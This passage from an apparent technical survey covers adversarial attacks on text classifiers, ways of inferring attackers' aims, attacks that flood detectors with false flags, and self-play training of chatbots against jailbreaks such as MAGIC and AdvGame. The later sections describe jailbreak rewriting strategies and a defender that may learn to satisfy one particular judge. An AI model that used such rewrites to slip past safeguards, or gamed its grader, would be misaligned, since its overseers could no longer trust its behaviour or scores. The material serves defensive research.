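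A2T had little effect on accuracy with unaltered texts. Accuracy rose from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDB and fell from 90.29% to 90.16% on sentence pairs. A variant that let a language model suggest substitutes lowered accuracy on sentence pairs to 87.87%. Yoo and Qi suspect that these substitutes often changed the meaning, so the original label no longer fitted. Giving the simulated attacker more freedom can therefore do harm if the extra changes make the label wrong.

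### Anticipating the attacker's next step

In ordinary adversarial training, the program finds a perturbation, and the defender treats it as fixed while updating the model. But a different model would have led to a different perturbation. Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, include this in the update. The defender is the leader and minimises

$$F(\theta)=L(\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i \ell\bigl(x_i,\delta_i^K(\theta),\theta\bigr)$$

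*L* is the ordinary loss. For classifiers, ℓ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the perturbation changes the model's predicted probabilities. The follower starts from a small random perturbation of the embeddings and improves it in *K* steps, each along the gradient of ℓ:

$$\delta^{k}=\delta^{k-1}+\eta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta^{k-1}}$$

Here η is the step size, and if the perturbation becomes too long, the program shortens it to the permitted length. Since every step depends on θ in a known way, the defender can differentiate through all *K* of them:

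$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}+\alpha\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\delta^K}\,\frac{d\delta^K}{d\theta}\right)$$

This is the gradient for a single text. The usual method leaves out its last product, which accounts for how the attack would change if the model changed.

A model with a single parameter θ shows the difference. Let the loss ℓ be θδ − δ²/2, and let the attacker take one gradient step from δ = 0 with η = 0.5. The attacker's gradient there is θ, so the step gives δ = 0.5θ. A defender who treats this value as fixed gets the gradient ∂ℓ/∂θ = δ = 0.5θ. A defender who first substitutes δ = 0.5θ into the loss gets 0.375θ², whose gradient is 0.75θ. This gradient is larger by 0.25θ because it accounts for how the attacker's step changes with θ.

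| Attacker's steps | Direct gradient | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5θ | 0.75θ |
| 2 | 0.75θ | 0.938θ |
| 3 | 0.875θ | 0.984θ |
| Optimum reached | θ | θ |

At the attacker's optimum, δ = θ, a small change in δ no longer affects the loss, so the attacker's reaction adds nothing to the gradient and the two gradients are equal. This makes it hard to accept Zuo and colleagues' claim that the usual formulation gives both players equal priority, since the defender already moves first in a min-max problem. The full gradient, which includes that reaction, matters because the simulated attacker stops before finding its best response.

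They stop it early on purpose, usually after one or two steps, because they want better performance on ordinary text rather than security, and a strong attacker can get in the way of that. Their main comparison is with SMART, an earlier method that perturbs embeddings but uses only the direct gradient:

| Benchmark | No adversarial training | SMART | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Vietnamese | 30.3 | 31.5 | 32.8 |
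| German to English | 34.7 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| French to English | 38.2 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| English to German | 28.4 | 29.1 | 29.6 |
| GLUE, average | 81.5 | 83.8 | 84.5 |
| Adversarial NLI | 46.8 | 47.8 | 49.3 |

The translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. GLUE is a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, and the starting model for it was BERT. Anticipating the attacker added about as much as SMART had on most of the translation tasks, but on GLUE it added only 0.7 of the 3.0 points gained. It requires a modest amount of extra computation.

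Adversarial NLI is the only one of these benchmarks that tests robustness. It uses the same task as SNLI, but with sentence pairs that people wrote to mislead models. The new model scores 2.5 points higher on it than ordinary BERT, but the pairs were written to fool other models. Nobody attacked the new model after seeing it, so the test leaves out the follower's response to the leader, which defines a Stackelberg game.

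### Errors that pay

The simulated attackers described so far gain from any error or any change in the answer. On a social network, somebody who posts abuse gains if the filter lets it through. The author of a harmless post gains nothing if the filter blocks it. We can write this as a matrix with one row for each true class and one column for each prediction:

| True class | Classified as harmless | Classified as abusive |
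|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless | 0 | 0 |

A worst-case attacker would have another 1 in the bottom right corner. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, argue that training a model to resist errors no attacker wants can weaken its defence against the ones attackers do want.

Suppose there are 100 abusive posts and 100 harmless ones. Of the abusive posts, 95 have an abuse score of 4 and the other 5 have a score of 2.7. Of the harmless posts, 80 score 0 and the other 20 score 1.5. Rewording can move any post's score by up to 1, and the filter blocks every post that scores above its threshold.

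| Threshold | Authors reword only abuse | Authors reword every post |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No errors | 20 harmless posts blocked |
| 2.6 | 5 abusive posts missed | 5 abusive posts missed |

A defender preparing for the worst case sets the threshold at 2.6, because rewording could raise the score of harmless posts from 1.5 to 2.5. That threshold lets five abusive posts through. If only abusive posters reword their messages, a threshold of 1.6 stops all the abusive posts without blocking any harmless ones.

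Ehrenberg and colleagues call an attacker who maximises a utility *u* over errors strategic. For an input *x* of class *y*, this attacker chooses

$$\delta_u=\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ u\bigl(y,f(x+\delta)\bigr)$$

where Δ is the set of permitted changes and *f* is the classifier. A strategic attacker can make the same changes as a worst-case attacker, but wants something more specific. In strategic training, the defender lists the utilities that seem plausible, calls this list the uncertainty set *U*, and trains against the most damaging one:

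$$\min_f\ \max_{u\in U}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(y,f(x+\delta_u)\bigr)\bigr]$$

If *U* contains every matrix with entries between 0 and 1, this is ordinary adversarial training. If it contains only a matrix of zeros, nobody attacks and the defender trains on unaltered data. Adding utilities to the set, and so more kinds of attacker, can raise the lowest error the defender could achieve but never lower it.

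Suppose the network distinguishes threats from insults and penalises insults less. The defender may not know whether people who post threats would bother to get them classified as insults. One matrix in *U* then rewards only "harmless", and another rewards any milder class:

| True class | Classified as harmless | Classified as an insult | Classified as a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
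| Insult | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The defender can train against this second matrix alone. It rewards every error that the first one does, so an attacker with the broader aim can cause an error whenever one with the narrower aim can. Ehrenberg and colleagues use the same shortcut to cover large uncertainty sets without trying every utility in them.

Earlier work on text filtering had already modeled an attacker who gains only from certain errors. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the spammer gained nothing when the filter blocked legitimate mail. Strategic training adds a way to train a neural network with many classes using the defender's beliefs about which errors help the attacker, and to widen those beliefs when the defender is unsure.

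### Gains and losses in the image experiments

Ehrenberg and colleagues tested strategic training only on images. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and GTSRB, a collection of German road signs. The attacker could change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range. The table shows accuracy for one network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, whose classes are all animals or vehicles:

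| Errors that pay | Training | No attack | Strategic attacker | Worst-case attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known error per class | Strategic | 90.6% | 76.6% | 30.2% |
| | Worst-case | 79.8% | 68.6% | 45.5% |
| Same kind, such as dog to cat | Strategic | 78.9% | 52.5% | 40.7% |
| | Worst-case | 79.8% | 49.6% | 45.5% |
| Different kind, such as dog to truck | Strategic | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
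| | Worst-case | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

Without adversarial training, the network got 93.1% of unaltered pictures right and essentially none under attack. When the defender knew the exact error the attacker wanted, training recovered most of the accuracy that worst-case training had lost on unaltered pictures. It recovered none of it when the defender knew only that the attacker wanted animals mistaken for other animals, or vehicles for other vehicles. Worst-case attacks tend to cause those errors anyway, so that knowledge rules out little.

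Guessing the attacker's aim wrong can greatly reduce accuracy. On another network, VGG, strategic training against attackers who try to get animals classified as vehicles gave 69.8% accuracy against them, 13.0 points more than worst-case training. But an attacker who knew about this choice and aimed for errors within the same kind cut accuracy to 23.8%, 22.6 points less than with worst-case training. If these were the only two possible attackers and the defender cared only about accuracy under attack, strategic training would be better only if the defender were at least 63% sure of the attacker's aim.

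The defender can hedge by sometimes training against a randomly chosen utility. This reduces both the gain from a correct guess and the loss from a wrong one. Even when all the utilities were random, the network was still less accurate against the most damaging single-target attacker than a network trained for the worst case. Ehrenberg and colleagues also tried to infer the utility matrix from past attacks, which would leave the defender less to guess.

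We can't infer from these percentages how much a moderation filter would gain. Posters can't change text in the small, continuous steps that pixels allow. The benefit also depends on which errors are easy to cause, and there is no reason to expect threats, insults and harmless posts to resemble one another the way dogs, cats and trucks do. A two-class filter has only one possible error for each true class, so the defender has fewer errors to leave undefended. Ehrenberg and colleagues leave text to future work.

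### A guarantee that needs no guess about motives

The obvious argument for worst-case training is that it protects against attackers whose aims the defender never imagined. If the model gives the same class to every permitted version of a text, an attacker limited to those versions can't gain by choosing one over another, so the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's utility, costs or beliefs. Ehrenberg and colleagues accept that worst-case training is safer in this sense for a given size of change, but they object that it reduces accuracy.

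For a filter that adds up the shares of words, such a guarantee is easy to check. If a spammer may change the message from the first example, "Cheap meds online, order today", by replacing "cheap" with "affordable" and "meds" with "medicine", the lowest possible score is 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.4. With the threshold at 2.3, the filter would block every version, whatever the sender's purpose. If the spammer may also write "m3ds", the lowest score falls to 1.6, and the defender would have to lower the threshold further and block more honest mail.

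Neural networks need a more elaborate calculation. Yoo and Qi describe methods that find a region containing every text the permitted substitutions could produce, then train the model to give the same answer throughout that region. Some use a box, with a lowest and highest value for each coordinate, while another uses the smallest convex region around the substitutes' embeddings. Both kinds of region include points that match no text, so the model has to withstand more than any attacker could do, which can reduce its accuracy.

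Training against an attack program such as A2T gives no such guarantee, because the program may miss the most damaging version of a text. Even a proven guarantee requires the defender to guess what attackers can do.

The defender can also require a guarantee only for posts where an error would benefit an attacker. In the moderation example, a threshold of 1.6 blocks every permitted version of all 100 abusive posts, whatever their authors want. The defender's only assumption about motives is that people won't reword harmless posts to get them blocked. That seems fairly safe when people can edit only their own posts, but less so on a site where they can edit what others have written.

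## Inferring the attacker from the attacks

Strategic training needs a list of the errors that attackers might want the model to make, and defenders often rely on judgement alone to write it. Past attacks are another source of information. If the changes spammers make depend on what they know and want, a defender might be able to infer their knowledge and goals from changes such as "m3ds" for "meds".

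A defender might ask whether somebody altered the text, what method they used, how much access to the filter they had, and what they hoped to gain. "M3ds" is almost certainly a deliberate respelling, but the method, access and aim behind it are harder to infer. A person or a program could have produced it, and senders with different knowledge and aims could have chosen the same spelling.

### Recognising the program

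In *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Xie, Brophy and colleagues built a benchmark, TCAB, to test how well a classifier can detect attacks and identify the method used. They trained three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) on each of six datasets: tweets about climate change, two sets of film reviews and three sets of online comments labelled for abuse. They then ran twelve attacks from two public toolkits, TextAttack and OpenAttack, and kept the 1,539,881 altered texts that changed a model's prediction. In the abuse datasets, they attacked only abusive comments.

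One way to identify an attack is to start with a BERT representation of the text and add three kinds of measurement. Some describe the text itself, such as its average word length and the number of unusual characters. Others come from language models and show how improbable each word is in its context. The rest come from the attacked model and include its internal activations and gradients for that text. A simple classifier then learns from these measurements.

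The classifier detected attacks with 84% to 97% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Identifying the specific attack was harder, with 45% to 71% accuracy across twelve possible answers ("unaltered" and eleven attacks, one of which appears in both toolkits), where guessing would give 8.3%. Xie and colleagues also tested detection of unfamiliar attacks by leaving one of three attacks out of the training data. Their better classifier still separated the omitted attack from unaltered text with 86% accuracy on average (range 66% to 98%).

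The errors in naming the method follow a pattern. These are approximate shares, averaged over datasets and attacked models:

| Method used | Toolkit | Named correctly | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | OpenAttack | nearly 100% | – |
| HotFlip | OpenAttack | 69% | Genetic, 21% |
| Genetic | OpenAttack | 63% | HotFlip, 18% |
| TextFooler | TextAttack | 48% | unaltered, 14% |
| FasterGenetic | TextAttack | 28% | TextFooler, 25% |

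VIPER is easy to recognise because it fills a text with accented letters. The classifier's confusion between Genetic and HotFlip is more surprising, because Genetic searches over combinations of words while HotFlip follows the model's gradient. Genetic and FasterGenetic search in similar ways, yet the classifier confused them less than 5% of the time. The classifier may partly be recognising the toolkit, for example by its handling of spaces and capital letters, or the number of changed words, which was higher for OpenAttack's methods.

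As Xie and colleagues point out, an attack program should be easier to identify from several of an account's messages than from a single text. In the table, the classifier labels 28% of FasterGenetic's texts and about 7% of TextFooler's as "FasterGenetic", so each such label favours FasterGenetic by about 4 to 1. Each "TextFooler" label favours TextFooler by about 2 to 1. If an account's messages receive three "FasterGenetic" labels and two "TextFooler" labels, the odds are about 19 to 1 for FasterGenetic, assuming that the sender used one of these two programs throughout and that the classifier's errors are independent.

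All of this identifies the program used in an attack, not the person who used it. Xie and colleagues assume that many attackers use whatever public tool is most convenient. If so, the same method appearing in many accounts may point to a coordinated campaign. But attacks by two strangers who both downloaded TextFooler would look the same, and the classifier would match someone who respells words by hand with whichever program produces the most similar text. TCAB contains no attacks written by people. The classifier also has to learn from attacks on each kind of text separately, so a provider couldn't train it on film reviews and use it on email.

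### Access to the model

The same group had already tried to infer more general attributes of an attack. In *What Models Know About Their Attackers*, Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on the attacked model's activations, using texts from eleven attack programs. The classifiers identified whether a program was white-box or black-box with 74% accuracy, whether it changed words or characters with 75%, and whether it was designed to keep the text coherent with 78%. Guessing would give 50%. On a dataset they weren't trained on, their accuracy fell to 50–55%. Classifiers that used a BERT representation instead did slightly better there, at 54–63%.

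The result for access is weaker than it looks. Only two of the eleven programs, HotFlip and TextBugger, counted as white-box, so the classifier may have learned to recognise those two programs rather than signs of access. Xie and colleagues say they treat access to the model's probabilities as white-box, yet they counted TextFooler, which needs those probabilities, as black-box. More importantly, the access a program needs can differ from the access its user has. An employee with the model's parameters could run a black-box program, and an outsider could run HotFlip on a substitute model and send the resulting text to the real one.

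Researchers had some success finding the words that an attack had altered. Their best method had an F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.53 for random guessing. In one review, an attack had changed "Vile and tacky" to "Hateful and dorky", and the method flagged all three words, including the unaltered "and". Finding the altered words could help a moderator reconstruct the original message.

### One attack, many possible attackers

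Choi and colleagues try to infer the attacker's knowledge, capability and objective themselves. Their program, SHERLOC, starts with a guess at an attacker, computes the best attack that such an attacker could make on each input, and adjusts the guess until these attacks match the observed ones:

$$\hat K,\hat C,\hat O=\arg\min_{K,\,C,\,O}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl\lVert \alpha_i-\alpha^*(x_i;K,C,O)\bigr\rVert$$

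Here α*_i* is the observed change to the input *x_i*, and α* is the change that an attacker with knowledge *K*, capability *C* and objective *O* would choose. The defender needs to know the inputs as they were before the attack, which an email provider rarely does. The defender also needs to know the mathematical form of the attacker's problem and must infer only the numbers in it.

A good match doesn't show that the defender has found the right attacker. Suppose a spammer can add office words and respell suspicious ones, and treat the amounts of each, α₁ and α₂, as continuous. The spammer wants the largest possible drop in the filter's score within a limited budget:

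$$\max_{\alpha}\ w\cdot\alpha \quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha^{\top}C\alpha\le 1$$

The vector *w* contains the drop the spammer expects from one unit of each change. *C* contains their costs, *c*₁ and *c*₂, so the budget condition is *c*₁α₁² + *c*₂α₂² ≤ 1. The best amount of each change is proportional to its expected drop divided by its cost. If the provider sees twice as much respelling as adding, the attack has the direction (1, 2), which at least two spammers would choose:

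| | Expected drops | Costs | Drop divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer A | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Spammer B | 1 and 1 | 1 and ½ | 1 and 2 |

Spammer A believes that respelling works twice as well as the other change. Spammer B thinks both changes work equally well but finds respelling half as burdensome. (If both changes were 5/3 as burdensome for B, the amounts would match exactly too.) Watching more of the same attacks would never distinguish the two spammers, but changing the filter might. If both learned that the two changes now lower the score equally, A would switch to equal amounts and B would not change.

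Choi and colleagues prove a more general result for linear models. For any observed attack, if the defender knows two of the attacker's three characteristics, some value of the third makes that attack optimal. When capability is the unknown, for example, the proof assumes that each change uses an amount of the budget equal to what the attacker gains from it. Every change that uses the whole budget is then equally good, including the observed one, so this explains the attack but doesn't predict it. If changes in all other directions used slightly more of the budget, the observed change and its exact reverse would be the only best choices.

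The proof covers fewer cases when the objective is unknown. It requires an invertible matrix of model weights, so the model must have as many outputs as inputs, and a spam filter with a single score doesn't. In Choi and colleagues' version of the attacker's problem, the spammer's objective would then be a single number, the value of a shift in the score, and changing it wouldn't change the best attack. A provider who knew the spammer's beliefs and costs could therefore predict the attack. If the spammer did something else, the provider would know it was wrong about the beliefs or the costs.

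### A wrong attacker can still be useful

In the experiments, SHERLOC reproduced the attacks almost perfectly on all the artificial datasets below, but how well it recovered the attacker varied widely. A score of 1 means it found the true value, and 0 means it did no better than its starting guess.

| What SHERLOC had to infer | Linear model, 2 features | Linear model, 16 features | Polynomial model, 16 features |
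|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Objective | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Knowledge | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.64–0.72 |

With a linear model, the best change is often the same for every input, so a second attack adds little information, but with a polynomial model it depends on the input, and each attack narrows the possibilities further. Even then, the attacker's knowledge was hard to infer. In a 12-feature test, increasing the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 raised the score only from about 0.47 to 0.50. On real data, some estimates of the attacker's capability were much further from the truth than the starting guess.

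Choi and colleagues trained models to resist the inferred attacker and compared them with models trained to resist the true one. When the attacker's knowledge was unknown, training against the inferred attacker gave 89% to 100% of the improvement gained by training against the true one. With handwritten digits and a linear model, it gave 95% to 97%, although SHERLOC had recovered almost nothing of what the attacker knew. When the attacker's objective was unknown, the range was 72% to 105%. A control given the same background information but no attacks achieved 15% to 20%, so the attacks supplied most of the useful information.

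However, there was often little room for improvement. In the handwritten digit example, knowing the true attacker raised the probability of the correct class by only 0.065. For capability, there was too little room for improvement to measure anything. The tests used linear regression, logistic regression and polynomial models on numerical data, not language models.

A defender can have the wrong model of the attacker and still stop the attacks. If spammers A and B send the same messages, the same filter stops both. Mistaking A for B matters only if the filter changes and the two respond differently.

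### Reading aims from errors

Ehrenberg and colleagues tested whether a defender could infer the utility matrix that strategic training needs from past attacks. They gave simulated attackers random aims, so that for pictures of each class, one, two or three of the possible wrong answers benefited the attacker. The defender tried to recover the matrix from either the classifier's answers or the exact changes to the pixels. To use the pixel changes, the defender simulated an attack towards every class and chose the class whose simulated attack looked most like the real one.

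Against an ordinary network nearly every attack succeeded, so the wrong answer was also the one that the attacker wanted. Either method recovered the whole matrix. A network with adversarial training resisted many of the attacks, and its answers became less informative:

| Wrong answers that pay, per class | Attacks with target identified from answers | Matrix entries recovered from answers | Matrix entries recovered from pixels |
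|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 90.0% | 100% |
| 2 | 71.4% | 85.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 85.8% | 76.7% | 100% |

When more answers benefit the attacker, an attack is more likely to reach one of them, which makes its target easier to identify. But attackers mostly reach the easy targets, so the defender sees little evidence of the hard ones and recovers less of the matrix. The defender also knew in advance how many answers benefited the attacker for each class.

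A moderation team would face the same problem with text. If the network classifies a threat as an insult, the attacker may have wanted that label, or may have tried to make the threat look harmless and only partly succeeded. Comparing the changes with simulated attacks could help, but the team would need the original post and a good idea of how the attacker rewrites text. With a two-class spam filter, there is almost nothing to infer, because the only error that helps a spammer is classifying spam as legitimate.

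### Whether any utility fits

Both of these methods assume that the attacker is maximising some utility. A test from economics checks that assumption without specifying the utility first. In the original case, an economist looks at what a shopper buys as prices change and asks whether any utility could explain those choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies the test to radars that adapt to the aircraft they track.

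Suppose that a provider knows how much effort each kind of change takes a spammer, and that this effort varies from week to week:

| | Effort per respelling | Effort per added word | Words respelled | Words added | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Week 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

In week 1 the spammer could have made week 2's changes with only 5 units of effort, so the spammer must have preferred week 1's three respellings and one added word. In week 2 the spammer could have made week 1's changes with 5 units, so the spammer must have preferred week 2's changes. No fixed utility that rises with every additional change can explain both choices.

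Afriat's theorem turns this reasoning into a general test. Let *p_k* be the costs in week *k* and *b_k* the choice. Some increasing utility explains all the choices exactly when there are numbers φ*_k* and positive numbers λ*_k* such that, for every pair of weeks,

$$\varphi_s-\varphi_k\le\lambda_k\,p_k\cdot(b_s-b_k)$$

Here φ*_k* is the utility of the choice in week *k*, and λ*_k* is the value of a little more effort. In the table, the product of costs and differences is 5 − 7 = −2 in both directions. Each week's choice would therefore need a lower utility than the other's, which is impossible. If the spammer had swapped the two choices and relied each week on the easier change, both products would be +2, and the choices would pass the test with equal utilities and λ = 1.

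A pass narrows the possible utilities to a set rather than a single one, because any rescaling that keeps the same order of preference predicts the same choices. A pass can also be weak evidence of rationality. A spammer who put 7 units of effort each week into a random mixture of the two changes would pass this two-week test about eight times in nine. If the total effort and the effort each change required never varied, any behaviour would pass. The test becomes stricter with more weeks and larger shifts in the effort required, and Krishnamurthy lets the observer cause such shifts deliberately. A provider could do something similar by making one kind of change harder, but a spammer's effort would still be difficult to measure.

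### Attackers who expect to be read

An attacker who knows about such tests can try to defeat them. Krishnamurthy raises this possibility for radars, asking how a smart sensor could deliberately act dumb. If either combination of changes in the example gets the message delivered, the spammer could choose the more laborious one every week, using 7 units of effort instead of 5 to look irrational. A defender can try to increase the extra effort needed to hide a strategy.

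*AdvMind* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes how to infer which wrong class an attacker wants an image classifier to choose. The attacker can only query the model, so each step towards that class takes a batch of queries with slightly different versions of the picture. The defender estimates the centre of each batch, follows how it moves from one batch to the next, and compares this movement with the gradient for every class. The class whose gradient best fits the movement over several batches is probably the target.

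The attacker can hide the target by mixing in fake queries that shift the apparent centre. To counter this, Pang and colleagues give outliers less weight when they estimate the centre. They also slightly alter the model's answers so that attacks on different classes move in more clearly different directions. When half of the queries were fake, their system identified the target about 75% of the time by the third batch of 100.

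On CIFAR-10, raising the share of fake queries to 60% cut the defender's success to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. It also cut the attacker's success to almost zero, because too few of the 100 queries were left to find a useful change. These results cover only the first ten batches, so a patient attacker might still succeed. Pang and colleagues also note that their method can't identify the target if the attacker works on a substitute model, and that it assumes a single attacker. A spammer who spread test emails over many accounts would be harder to follow.

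An attacker can also target the detector itself. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes a program that alters a text until a detector flags it, while the classifier still labels it correctly. If moderators check every flagged post, this wastes their time and may persuade them that the detector is unreliable. Rusert tested three detectors, including the frequency-guided one by Mozes and colleagues, on news and film reviews. The share of texts left unflagged fell by an average of 20 to 71 percentage points, depending on the detector and dataset. The classifiers' accuracy stayed the same or rose.

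Rusert counts these flags as false alarms. The flags correctly mark texts that a program had altered, but it is wrong to conclude from them that the aim was to fool the classifier. Three people who saw each text along with both systems' answers agreed with the detector on 41% of these texts, compared with 67% of texts from an ordinary attack and 87% of unaltered ones. There were only 40 texts of each kind, and the three people often disagreed with each other.

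A model of an attacker who values only classification errors can't explain why an attacker would make a change that takes effort and causes no error. A program that searched only among objectives of that kind would still return the best fit, and the defender might mistake a successful attack on the moderators for a failed attack on the classifier.

Training one of the detectors on these texts helped only a little. In three tests on short film reviews, its accuracy against new ones rose from 3–11% to 12–16%. Rusert had more success ignoring the detector when the classifier was very confident. On news, this rule raised the frequency-guided detector's accuracy on the misleading texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, but lowered its detection of ordinary attacks from 96.8% to 88.9%. However, the attacker had produced the test texts without knowing about the rule.

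If an attacker expects this kind of analysis, defenders can reasonably reliably tell only whether somebody altered the text. The attacker can use a common public program to look like a beginner, and can run it with any level of access. Several aims may also explain the same change, even if nobody is trying to hide one. An unusual word or spelling can be suspicious regardless of who put it there or why, but an attacker who can test drafts on the detector may find changes that it misses. A provider can use a detector to choose which messages to examine more closely, as long as the moderators can keep up with the flags.

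## Language models trained as attacker and defender

A defender who learns about attackers from past messages can prepare only for attacks that resemble those messages. Another approach is to train one language model to write new attacks while a second model learns to resist them. The attacks in this section are jailbreaks, requests worded to get a chatbot to give help it is supposed to refuse.

### The training loop

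Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, start with 30,000 seed requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. An attacker model rewrites each seed, a defender model answers the rewritten request without seeing the seed, and a third model, the judge, labels the answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both players so that texts that earned high rewards become more likely:

$$\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_D(s,x,y)\bigr],\qquad \max_{\pi_A}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_A(s,x,y)\bigr],\qquad x\sim\pi_A(\cdot\mid s),\quad y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)$$

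Here *s* is the seed, *x* the rewritten request and *y* the answer. π_A and π_D are the probabilities that the attacker and defender produce a given text, and *r_A* and *r_D* are their rewards.

In the adversarial-training formula, the attacker searches a fixed set *P* of permitted versions, such as all combinations of listed synonyms. A learned attacker can write anything, including a story or a request in another language, and training determines which rewrites it tends to produce. But the rewrite must keep the seed request's purpose. If the attacker turns a harmful request into a harmless one, the defender is not wrong to answer helpfully, just as "neutral" was the right answer after an attack program changed "mouth" to "car".

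MAGIC's reward has one part for safety and one for refusing at the right time. If both parts have size 1, the players earn:

| Seed | Answer | Safety part | Refusal part | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but no refusal | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Helpful | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

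The attacker also earns a reward for using the correct output format. It is instructed to stay on the seed's topic, but its reward doesn't depend on whether it does. An attacker that turned a harmless seed into a harmful request would therefore be rewarded when the defender correctly refused.

To update the defender, the program freezes the attacker and has the defender write a group of answers to the same request. It then compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

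$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If three answers earn 2 and one earns −2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation about 1.7. Each good answer gets an advantage of about 0.6 and the bad one about −1.7, so the update makes the bad answer much less likely. The program then freezes the defender and updates the attacker on groups of rewrites in the same way. If all the rewrites in a group fail equally, their advantages are zero, so the attacker learns nothing from them about how to succeed.

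A chatbot with safety training usually refuses to write jailbreaks, so Wen and colleagues first trained the attacker on 8,800 rewrites of 440 harmful requests. The rewrites covered 20 strategies, and another language model had added reasoning to them.

### What the judge's mistakes do

Both players' rewards depend on the judge. If the judge overlooks harmful instructions in short stories, the defender is penalized too little for writing such stories and the attacker is rewarded too little for requesting them, so training does little to expose or repair the defender's weakness. If the judge mistakes ordinary chemistry for dangerous advice, the attacker is rewarded for asking ordinary chemistry questions and the defender learns to refuse them. MAGIC counts answers that the judge labels "controversial" as harmful, which should reduce the number of harmful answers it misses but probably increases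 the number of harmless answers it treats as harmful.

The choice of judge also affects the results. On plain harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench, MAGIC lowered the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 25.0% to 1.9% as judged by Qwen3Guard, which had also supplied the training rewards. In a separate evaluation judged by GPT-4o, the rate on plain HarmBench requests fell only from 25.6% to 13.4%. In *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, the figures for two other base models show reductions of at least 94% with the training judge and of 37% and 65% with GPT-4o. The two evaluations used different software, which may explain part of the gap, but the same pattern would appear if the defender had partly learned to satisfy one particular judge.

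Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, have the judge compare two answers instead of scoring each one, because they expect comparisons to be more reliable. When they had the judge score answers separately, the attack success rate rose from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests. The training rewards in that run had looked better, but they came from a different kind of judge and so weren't strictly comparable.

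### Four designs

Self-RedTeam, a 2025 system, uses one model as both attacker and defender. According to Wen et al. and Paulus et al., the model alternates between writing attacks and answering them, and the attacker's reward is the opposite of the defender's.

Paulus and colleagues' system, AdvGame, trains two separate models at the same time. When a request is harmful, the defender should deflect it, which means giving safe, related information instead of the help requested. When a request is harmless, the defender should comply. The attacker gains from compliance with harmful requests and from deflection of harmless ones. A rewrite that changes the meaning of the seed always loses to one that keeps it. Given a preferred answer *y_w* and a rejected answer *y_l*, the defender's loss is

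$$\ell=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\bigr),\qquad g(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where π_ref is the model before training, *g* is positive for answers that have become more likely since then, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. If the first becomes twice as likely and the second half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63. The attacker has the same kind of loss for pairs of rewrites.

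MAGIC also has two models but trains them in turn. Wen and colleagues treat the interaction as a sequential game, because the defender sees the attacker's request before answering.

The fourth design, ACE-Safety, adds a search. Li and Song (2027), in *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning*, present a revised version called MACE. Its attacker chooses among eight categories of rewriting, such as role-play, emotional appeals and changes of format. It can build on earlier rewrites for up to eight steps, with at most 50 rewrites per request. The search spends more attempts on sequences that have scored well but still tries neglected ones. GPT-4 scores harmfulness (*h*), responsibility (*r*) and agreement with the original request (*c*) from 1 to 10, and the rewards are

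$$r_A=\tfrac12(h+c),\qquad r_D=\tfrac12(10-h+r)$$

MACE also gives more weight to successes that were rare or took many steps, based on 1 − *S*/(*NL*), where *S*/*N* is the share of attempts that succeeded and *L* is the number of steps. A one-step rewrite that works half the time gets 0.5, and a four-step rewrite that works once in ten attempts gets 0.975. Li and Song call this a heuristic, since an eight-step rewrite that always works would still get 0.875. Each training round combines current attacks, the newest attacker's attacks on the previous defender, and old attacks that still work after the latest update.

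### Attack success, helpfulness and refusals

Wen and colleagues and Paulus and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5-7B and the Self-RedTeam version of it that its developers had released. Their results are therefore easier to compare than most:

| Percentages for Qwen2.5-7B | Original | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested by | Wen | Wen | Wen | Paulus | Paulus | Paulus |
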